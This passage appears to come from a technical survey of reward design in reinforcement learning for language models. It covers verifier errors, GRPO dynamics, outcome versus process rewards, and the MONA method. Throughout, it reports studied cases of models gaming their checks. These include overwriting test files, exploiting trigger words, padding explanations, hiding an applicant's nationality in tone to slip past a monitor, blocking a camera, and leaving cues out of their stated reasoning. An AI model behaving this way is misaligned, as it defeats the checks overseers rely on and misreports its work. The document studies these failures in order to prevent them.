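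The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurements, so the agent may have partly learned to avoid detection. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new attempts, including ones the monitor had not flagged, and adding any new tricks to its list. METR warned in 2025 that penalising detected cheating can teach models to cheat more subtly. It suggested using a monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them, without punishing the model.

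Whether copying a fix counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. A user with a broken program may be happy if the agent finds an existing fix, but a developer training the agent wants it to learn to repair programs, because most new problems have no published fix to copy.

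## Which checking errors training amplifies

Software tests accept some bad programs and reject some good ones, so developers have to train models with imperfect checks. Whether an outcome reward still specifies the task despite a checking error depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger that error. This explains much of the difference between experimental results. In some experiments, a check that is wrong a fifth of the time lowers accuracy by about one point. In others, an error that at first affects very few answers leaves the model unable to do the task at all.

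### Two right answers and two false ones

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a programming problem. Two are correct, two are wrong but pass the tests, and the other 12 fail. GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone, so each of the four accepted answers has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected answer has −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the two false positives as strongly as the two correct answers.

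How much training amplifies a false positive depends on how often the model already produces it and how easily the model can repeat it on other problems. A slip that one problem's tests happen to miss will probably fail on the next problem. Overwriting the tests, however, works on every problem and may be easier to learn than programming.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword or format. Random errors occur at the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

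### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These are also the expected rewards of a correct and a wrong answer, so the difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. As long as J is positive, training makes correct answers more common. According to this analysis, noise changes how fast the model learns but not its final performance, and with J = 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

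Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping test results at random. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
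| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined whether the model improved. The claim about where training ends up is less well supported, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives (correct answers that the verifier rejects). The formula may explain this. For a question that the model gets right 12.8 percent of the time, J/σ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives but only 0.68 when they are all false positives, because accepting so many wrong answers makes the rewards vary more. Once the model gets most answers right, J/σ is lower for false negatives. False positives may therefore do more harm only early in training.

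Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report more tolerance of checking errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that they would invert every test result for all the answers to it. With a 20 percent chance of inversion, the final score was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. With a 30 percent chance, the score was 2 points below the clean run's, and with 40 percent, performance dropped substantially.

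Noise that inverts every result in a group is unusually mild. It reverses every advantage in the group, so with a 20 percent chance of inversion the average update still points in the right direction, at 60 percent of its strength. Noise that flips each result separately can reward both correct and wrong answers in the same group. If only 2 of 16 answers are correct and each result has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, an average of 1.8 correct and 1.4 wrong answers receive the reward. In the experiments, flipping 10 percent of results separately lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 percent, whereas inverting 10 percent of groups lowered it only to 89.1 percent.

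Tolerance also varies between models in ways J does not predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, although J was still 0.4.

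### The same mistake every time

A real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out as independent random errors do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this matters. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python problems, rewarding some runs with the original tests, about three per problem, and others with about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the largest difference he would treat as unimportant, 1.5 points.

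After 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 points better on new problems than those trained on the weak tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The weak tests therefore did almost no harm, even though they had inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. This measured inflation was also partly an artefact of the stricter tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded answers that the stricter tests rejected, and confirmed a real mistake in about 48 percent of them.

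The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives reached its long-run level in the first few steps and didn't grow after that, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The share didn't grow in two other small models either. Zhang could predict where false positives would occur by sampling 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The correlation between this estimate and the false positives rewarded in training was 0.80.

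These mistakes looked unintentional, and each was specific to one problem. In the experiment, the models could not tamper with the tests, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with errors that a model could trigger by what it wrote. The models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, had to add and subtract decimals. One verifier was correct except that it accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", and another made the same exception for "python".

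Gupta and Joshi found that with "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Its accuracy improved to 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. With "python", it learned to write what looked like a program and then made up the program's output, and its accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent.

Either word, "Certainly" or "python", guarantees the reward, so a model that always uses one gains nothing more from correct arithmetic. "Python" does more damage because it comes with pretending to run code, which replaces the working, whereas "Certainly" comes with an ordinary worked solution.

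A third verifier accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Once all the answers in a group received the same reward, GRPO had no differences to learn from, and the model stopped improving. Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical notation, the model stopped using that notation and eventually did about as well as with a correct verifier.

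The overall error rate did not predict these results. In one comparison, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers on only one side of the correct value caused a collapse, while a verifier that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more errors, caused only a plateau. A checking error also has to produce reward reliably for training to amplify it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Suppose a model answers correctly 60 percent of the time without the trigger and never with it. Using a trigger that always works raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1, but using one that works half the time lowers it to 0.5.

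Plesner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score later fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge had only one training run, but the shortfall with the smaller judge is much larger than the mild losses from random noise in the same paper.

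### A small number of bad examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that they could either solve or cheat on. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for the solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, determines whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

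Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. After the imitation training, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to between 80 and 90 percent during training, and to over 96 percent in the final evaluation.

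The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test to pass anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after seeing the examples, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20 percent of the time. But when at least 5 percent of a smaller set of 2,000 examples showed cheating, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time. It started cheating sooner when the share of cheating examples was larger.

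*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with a set of examples, 10 percent of which showed cheating. The model trained with ordinary RLVR again quickly learned to cheat. Adding a learned reward for resembling the examples produced a model that cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. This result depended on most of the examples being free of cheating.

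### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for this kind of failure. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and they treat training as continuous movement in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). By the product rule, it falls whenever

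p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss from wrong answers making up a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. In the group of 16, p is 0.25 and q is 0.5, so 12.5 percent of answers are correct. If p rises to 0.30 and q to 0.65, the average reward rises by a fifth, but the share of correct answers falls to 10.5 percent.

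Moya and colleagues identify two influences on q. The first is the share of accepted answers that are false positives. False positives contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so a larger share tends to produce further growth. The second is how much correct answers and false positives have in common. A change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour false positives even more, or it may work against them, and q falls if that effect is strong enough.

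They also prove that a developer cannot tell from the verifier's rewards and the model's answers alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The verifier would give the same rewards if every accepted answer were correct, so the training records would be identical. For the same reason, no method that relies only on these records can be guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct answers. The filtering in the Countdown-Code experiment had this limitation because it used the same test that the cheating solutions had passed.

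Independently checking some of the accepted answers removes this obstacle. In a language-model experiment where reward was rising while correctness fell, Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct the updates, and correctness began to rise again. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward.

### The same wrong answer on many questions

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, try to explain why false positives grow in some experiments and not in others. They start with a case in which false positives cannot grow relative to correct answers. If training penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour and finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it makes accepted answers more common without changing the proportions among them. The group with two correct answers and two false positives would then lead to a model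 that is right half the time.

Actual training departs from this because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the questions. A question whose verifier accepts a particular wrong answer pushes the model towards it, and a question whose verifier rejects it pushes the model away. Suppose the model gives this answer equally often to every question, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. If V is the average reward over all answers, then without GRPO's division by the standard deviation the answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. Its average advantage is

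u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

With an average reward of 0.5, a wrong answer that passes on 80 percent of questions becomes more common, while one that passes on 30 percent becomes less common. The average reward rises as the model improves, so a wrong answer can spread early in training and become rarer later. Li and colleagues' full formula weights each question by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and by how strongly an update on one question affects the others.

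One experiment used 64 single-digit multiplication questions. For each question, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. In one condition every question had its own wrong number, and in another all 64 shared the same one, but the false-positive rate was the same in both. Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong.

| | A different wrong number for each question | The same wrong number for all |
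|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were wrong after training | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Correct answers after training | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The increase to 16 percent is weak evidence by itself. The ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, and half ended below the starting level of about 13 percent. At three times the learning rate, however, the shared wrong answer grew in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. It also grew strongly with GRPO. To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model. The number of questions with the same wrong answer then no longer made a difference.

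They then compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong numbers on every question, one shared by all the questions and one unique to each. Removing the shared number eliminates as many errors as removing all the unique ones, but at the higher learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher after the first repair. At the lower rate the difference was 8 points.

The theory fits the conflicting experiments reasonably well. Each wrong program in Zhang's study works on only one problem, while rewriting the test file works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those experiments. They also note that Zhang's false positives held steady, whereas a strong version of their effect would have made them rarer. The theory also doesn't explain why "python" destroyed the model's ability to do the task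 and "Certainly" didn't, even though both worked on every question.

### Judging a verifier before training

A developer who knows only a verifier's error rates can easily misjudge it. Gupta and Joshi cite MATH-500 measurements in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge, so the judge should only slow training down. But some judges accept empty or generic text, and in one experiment they describe, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

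Knowing what triggers a false positive is more informative. The dangerous triggers work reliably and on many questions, are easy for the model to produce, and replace the skill it is supposed to learn. They can be rare at first, as the cheating examples in Countdown-Code were. Ray's simple search over ready-made responses fooled his faulty arithmetic and data-format checkers in at most four tries, so a developer can look for some of these weaknesses before training.

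Model size limits how far these results carry.

| Experiment | Kind of error | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | wrong answers shared between questions | 0.0001 billion parameters |
| Zhang | gaps in real tests | 1.5 billion |
| Rad and colleagues | random | 3 billion |
| Egashira and colleagues | random and triggered by the model | 7 billion |
| Khalifa and colleagues | tampering with the test | 8 billion |
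| Plesner and colleagues | random, and errors by learned judges | 9 billion |

The evidence that gaps in real tests do little harm comes only from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the direct evidence for Li and colleagues' mechanism comes from a network about ten thousand times smaller. The evidence that models exploit errors they can trigger extends to 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the increase in shortcuts on the train puzzles appeared in a model of similar size. Zhang's finding that gaps do little harm is the result most likely to change with scale, because a stronger model can find tricks that a weaker one would never try. The result for purely random errors should hold up better, because even a stronger model cannot learn to trigger them.

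## Right answers from wrong reasoning, and whether to reward the means

A verifier can judge every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4, although the correct answer is 9/16. If the training questions include 16/64, an outcome reward reinforces the trick as strongly as it reinforces proper division.

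A designer who only wants right answers still has to worry about a model reaching them by a trick, because the trick fails on other questions. If she wants a proof, an explanation or a fair decision, the reasoning is also part of the task.

### Why sound reasoning might win anyway

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding only the final answer still favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. The pupil's trick, for example, fails on most fractions, whereas proper division usually works.

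Let α be the chance that a response with sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for a response with unsound reasoning, and p the share of responses whose reasoning is sound. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. This is the same calculation as for a verifier with random errors, with α − β in place of J, because a check of the answer is in effect a noisy check of the reasoning.

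Wen and colleagues assume that α is larger than β because a model that has learned from a huge amount of text should have strong logical habits. They acknowledge that this may not always hold. A model can also learn biases that happen to produce right answers, and training could then reinforce those biases.

The argument has another gap. The theorem is about the average over all unsound responses, but one kind of unsound reasoning can succeed far more often than the rest. The numbers in this table are invented.

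| Reasoning | Share of responses | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Unsound, using a shortcut that often works | 10% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Unsound in other ways | 60% | 10% | −0.63 |
| All unsound responses together | 70% | 20% | −0.43 |

The theorem holds here, since unsound responses have a negative advantage on average, but training still makes the shortcut more common. Once the other unsound responses have mostly disappeared, the average reward rises above 0.8 and the shortcut's advantage becomes negative, but the pressure against it is weak. If half the responses use the shortcut and half are sound, its advantage is only −0.14. If the shortcut works every time on the training questions, its advantage never becomes negative.

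### Flawed reasoning late in training

Wen and colleagues also wanted to settle a dispute about what RLVR teaches. Trained models usually beat their base models on a single attempt, but when each model gets many attempts and needs only one right answer, the base models often catch up. Some researchers concluded that the base models already contain all the correct reasoning and training only makes it more frequent.

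One right answer among many attempts is weak evidence of correct reasoning, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a question would include the right answer about 64 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of maths problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

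They then repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning improved. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after about 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO can't remove these flaws, because a question provides no learning signal once every response to it is right. On harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

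An 8-billion-parameter language model derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to check. It may have missed errors or favoured reasoning that resembled its own. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Their results are reasonable evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning on average, but they show that a model can reach nearly perfect accuracy on its training questions while much of its reasoning is still unsound.

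### When the proof is the answer

DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion about its own method. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a reward for final answers an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. They report that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. Many theorems also have no final answer to check.

They therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored each proof in a sample 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. This verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

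This reward had the same weakness as a reward for final answers, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for this same rating, so independent ratings by mathematicians would have been better evidence that the analyses improved.

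Next, they trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward, provided that it used the required format, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment) × (quality of self-assessment).

A worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model claims it is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

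The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation that included 64 checks of each candidate proof. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the learned verifier's grades.

Unlike many of the learned process reward models discussed earlier, this verifier led to real improvement. Shao and colleagues first trained it on expert scores, used a second model to check its criticisms, and retrained it as the proofs became harder to judge. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid such repeated retraining with R1.

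It is also debatable whether grading a proof counts as rewarding the process, because the proof is itself the outcome the question asks for. Lines of working are only steps towards the outcome when the question asks for something else, such as a number.

### Words that resemble reasoning

The case for rewarding reasoning is weaker when the reward measures only how the reasoning looks. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. These models often did worse when they reasoned before answering, and longer reasoning made their answers even worse. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards only the answer and its format. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so β can be fairly high.

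Their method, CESAR, gives five points for a correct answer and adds several smaller rewards. One is for using words from the question and the chosen answer in the reasoning. Another is for phrases typical of logical argument and for technical terms about sound. A third increases as the reasoning gets shorter. Fan and colleagues report that the trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio on one audio benchmark, and that reasoning now improved its answers.

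A model could earn all the smaller rewards with an invalid argument that used the right vocabulary. The benchmark results suggest that the added rewards helped training. They are weaker evidence that the rewards identify sound reasoning, although an AI judge also preferred the trained model's reasoning to that of other models.

### An exact reward for explanations

To properly compare rewards for reasoning, researchers need to know how good each piece of reasoning is. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute this exactly. An access policy allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. The decision depends on up to ten features of the situation, including the user's role, the recipient's domain and whether the message contains passwords. A language model receives the situation, the policy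 and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

A good explanation names the features that determined the decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can find every minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

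The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation cites. If an explanation cites eight features and only three belong to a minimal set, its precision is 0.375. Even with perfect recall, it scores only 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55 before any deductions.

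Arunkumar and colleagues compared this reward with several flawed ones. Before training, they measured how often each flawed reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. A reward that checks only whether the explanation states the right decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually both state it. A sufficiency reward, which checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, had an error of 0.208. It can't detect padding, because an explanation that cites every feature always passes.

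They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps on each reward. The table gives the exact score on 96 explanations for policies not seen in training. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Entries with two figures show two runs.

| Reward used in training | Exact score after training | Steps without a learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Right decision stated | 0.714 | 137 |
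| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Exact formula, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |
| Exact formula, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |

Training on the exact reward raised the score to 0.871 on average. With the outcome reward, nearly every explanation stated the right decision from the start, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Training on the outcome reward gave a score of 0.714, which is within the margin of error of the starting score.

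In the first sufficiency run, the sufficiency reward reached 0.940 on the unseen policies while the exact score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered and received a perfect sufficiency score. The word count hardly changed, so a length limit would not have revealed the padding.

A fixed program computes the sufficiency reward, but the model still exploited it. The reward that used a language model to identify the cited features did no measurable harm in its one run. This is further evidence against treating rules as safe and learned judges as unsafe. The language model's role was narrow, though, because the program still determined which of those features mattered.

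The experiment is a harsh test of outcome rewards because the prompt already states the decision the model has to repeat. A bad explanation passes as easily as a good one, so α and β are both close to 1. This removes the difference between them that Wen and colleagues rely on. An outcome reward gives much more information about the reasoning on a hard maths problem, where the answer is difficult to reach without sound reasoning.

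The exact scores also measure only whether an explanation names the features that determined the policy's decision. They don't measure sound reasoning in general, or whether the explanation describes how the language model produced its text. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, and the method needs a policy that a program can analyse completely.

The harm replicated in direction but was smaller. In the original runs, models trained on the sufficiency reward ended an average of 0.218 points below those trained on the exact reward. In ten comparisons with a second version of the software, they ended lower every time, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points. The difference was larger than two standard errors in seven of the ten. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

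It was also unclear whether the exact reward helped outside the artificial policies. On explanations for five real access policies, models trained on it scored 0.740 and 0.745, against 0.728 for the untrained model, a difference that could be due to chance. The model that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779, because citing nearly everything lowered its score only slightly on these policies. Its lead could also be due to chance.

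### Judging a step before its results are known

Some researchers want to reward good steps even when the outcome is easy to measure. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought distinguished process-based systems from outcome-based ones. A process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning directly.

They make two arguments for process-based systems. For some tasks, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, there is no outcome to use as a reward, at least not in time for training. And as systems become more capable, training them on outcome measures gives them a reason to game those measures, possibly with catastrophic results.

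One commenter on the Ought post argued that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it on specifying the outcome. The train puzzle experiment supports this, since a better check of the final answer removed the shortcuts without any supervision of the reasoning. But a better check doesn't help with a forecast whose outcome won't be known for 30 years.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of judging steps into a training method. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives the early action credit for rewards that arrive later.

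MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that each action is reinforced only by its own immediate reward, as if the discount factor were zero. An agent trained this way would normally neglect the future, so an overseer adds a reward for how useful she expects the action to be later. She must judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the task, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed.

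| First step | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but very easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, such as a set in which every correct output was the same. It then wrote programs that passed these tests without solving the whole task, so it earned a high reward but did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the thorough tests. As the table shows, MONA gives easy and thorough tests the same credit, which removes the reason to prefer easy ones but doesn't reward thoroughness.

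A second experiment more closely matches the case of right answers reached through wrong reasoning. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the decision the reward counted as correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

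With ordinary training, the model made more correct decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were favourable for Welsh applicants and doubtful for English applicants with the same finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

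The overseer's judgement has to be independent of real results. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions from it, and the model again learned to hide the nationality. The step reward in *Rewarding Progress* is similarly tied to the outcome, which helps when the outcome measures what the designer wants. In the summary experiment it didn't, because the designer did not want the model to use nationality at all.

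The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both into the hole, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in a single block as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task, but it still succeeded without cheating in some settings.

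MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which top players thought was a mistake until it proved brilliant. In Go, where winning is exactly what the designer wants, rewarding only the outcome is clearly better. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

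### Reasoning that nobody grades

A model's written reasoning also lets people see why it gave an answer. If training rewards reasoning that satisfies a judge, the model may learn to write what the judge likes and leave out what influenced its answer. Reasoning that doesn't affect the reward therefore tends to be more informative.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models' stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They looked only at cases where the cue changed the model's answer, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

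DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. Two other pairs of models differed in the same direction. But the rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the suggested answer, R1 acknowledged its influence 25 percent of the time. When a user replied that an answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, no model acknowledged the influence in more than a few percent of cases.

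Chua and Evans suggest that the reward explains part of the difference. R1's reward came mainly from rules that check the answer, so admitting a cue didn't lower it. Developers of older models typically used reward models that score the whole response, including the reasoning. To test whether such a reward model would penalise honesty, they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses to the same question, one that admitted the cue and one that didn't. The scores strongly favoured the responses that hid the cue, perhaps because they seemed more confident and better argued.

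This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that Chua and Evans could not access. R1's training also included some rewards for its reasoning, for using one language and for being harmless. R1 also writes much longer reasoning than V3, which gives it more opportunities to mention a cue. Even when the cue was the professor's opinion, R1 did not acknowledge it in 41 percent of the answers it changed, so leaving reasoning out of the reward does not make the reasoning complete.

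The loan experiment suggests that monitors don't cause every hidden influence. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, but conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that training for correct decisions taught it to convey the information indirectly.

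### What a reward for the means can change

The arguments for judging means and for leaving reasoning alone conflict less than they seem to, because the first are often about actions rather than reasoning. An action has effects whether or not anyone reads about it. If a robot breaks a vase or a coding agent opens a file with the solutions, penalizing that action discourages something the designer wants to prevent. The agent may learn to hide the action instead, but a better monitor could still detect it.

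A model's private reasoning affects the world only through the answer or action that follows it. If a penalty removes a suspicious sentence from the reasoning, the model may still act on the same consideration, and the developer loses evidence of it. The Qwen Team's monitor of coding agents avoided much of this problem by penalising the commands the agents ran and the pages they opened.

A text can also be what the designer asked for. The proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 and the explanations of access decisions are meant for readers, so it makes sense to reward their quality. The rewritten loan application also affects the next step, because it is the only information the decision-maker receives. A developer can grade texts like these without including the model's private reasoning in the reward.

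Doing so will leave in place some of the flawed reasoning that Wen and colleagues found behind right answers. The developer can reduce it by choosing questions on which bad reasoning is less likely to succeed, such as ones with many possible answers, or several that call for the same method. For example, a pupil who simplifies fractions by crossing out the sixes will get 16/64 right but 36/64 wrong.

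## Terminal rewards and the goal an agent learns

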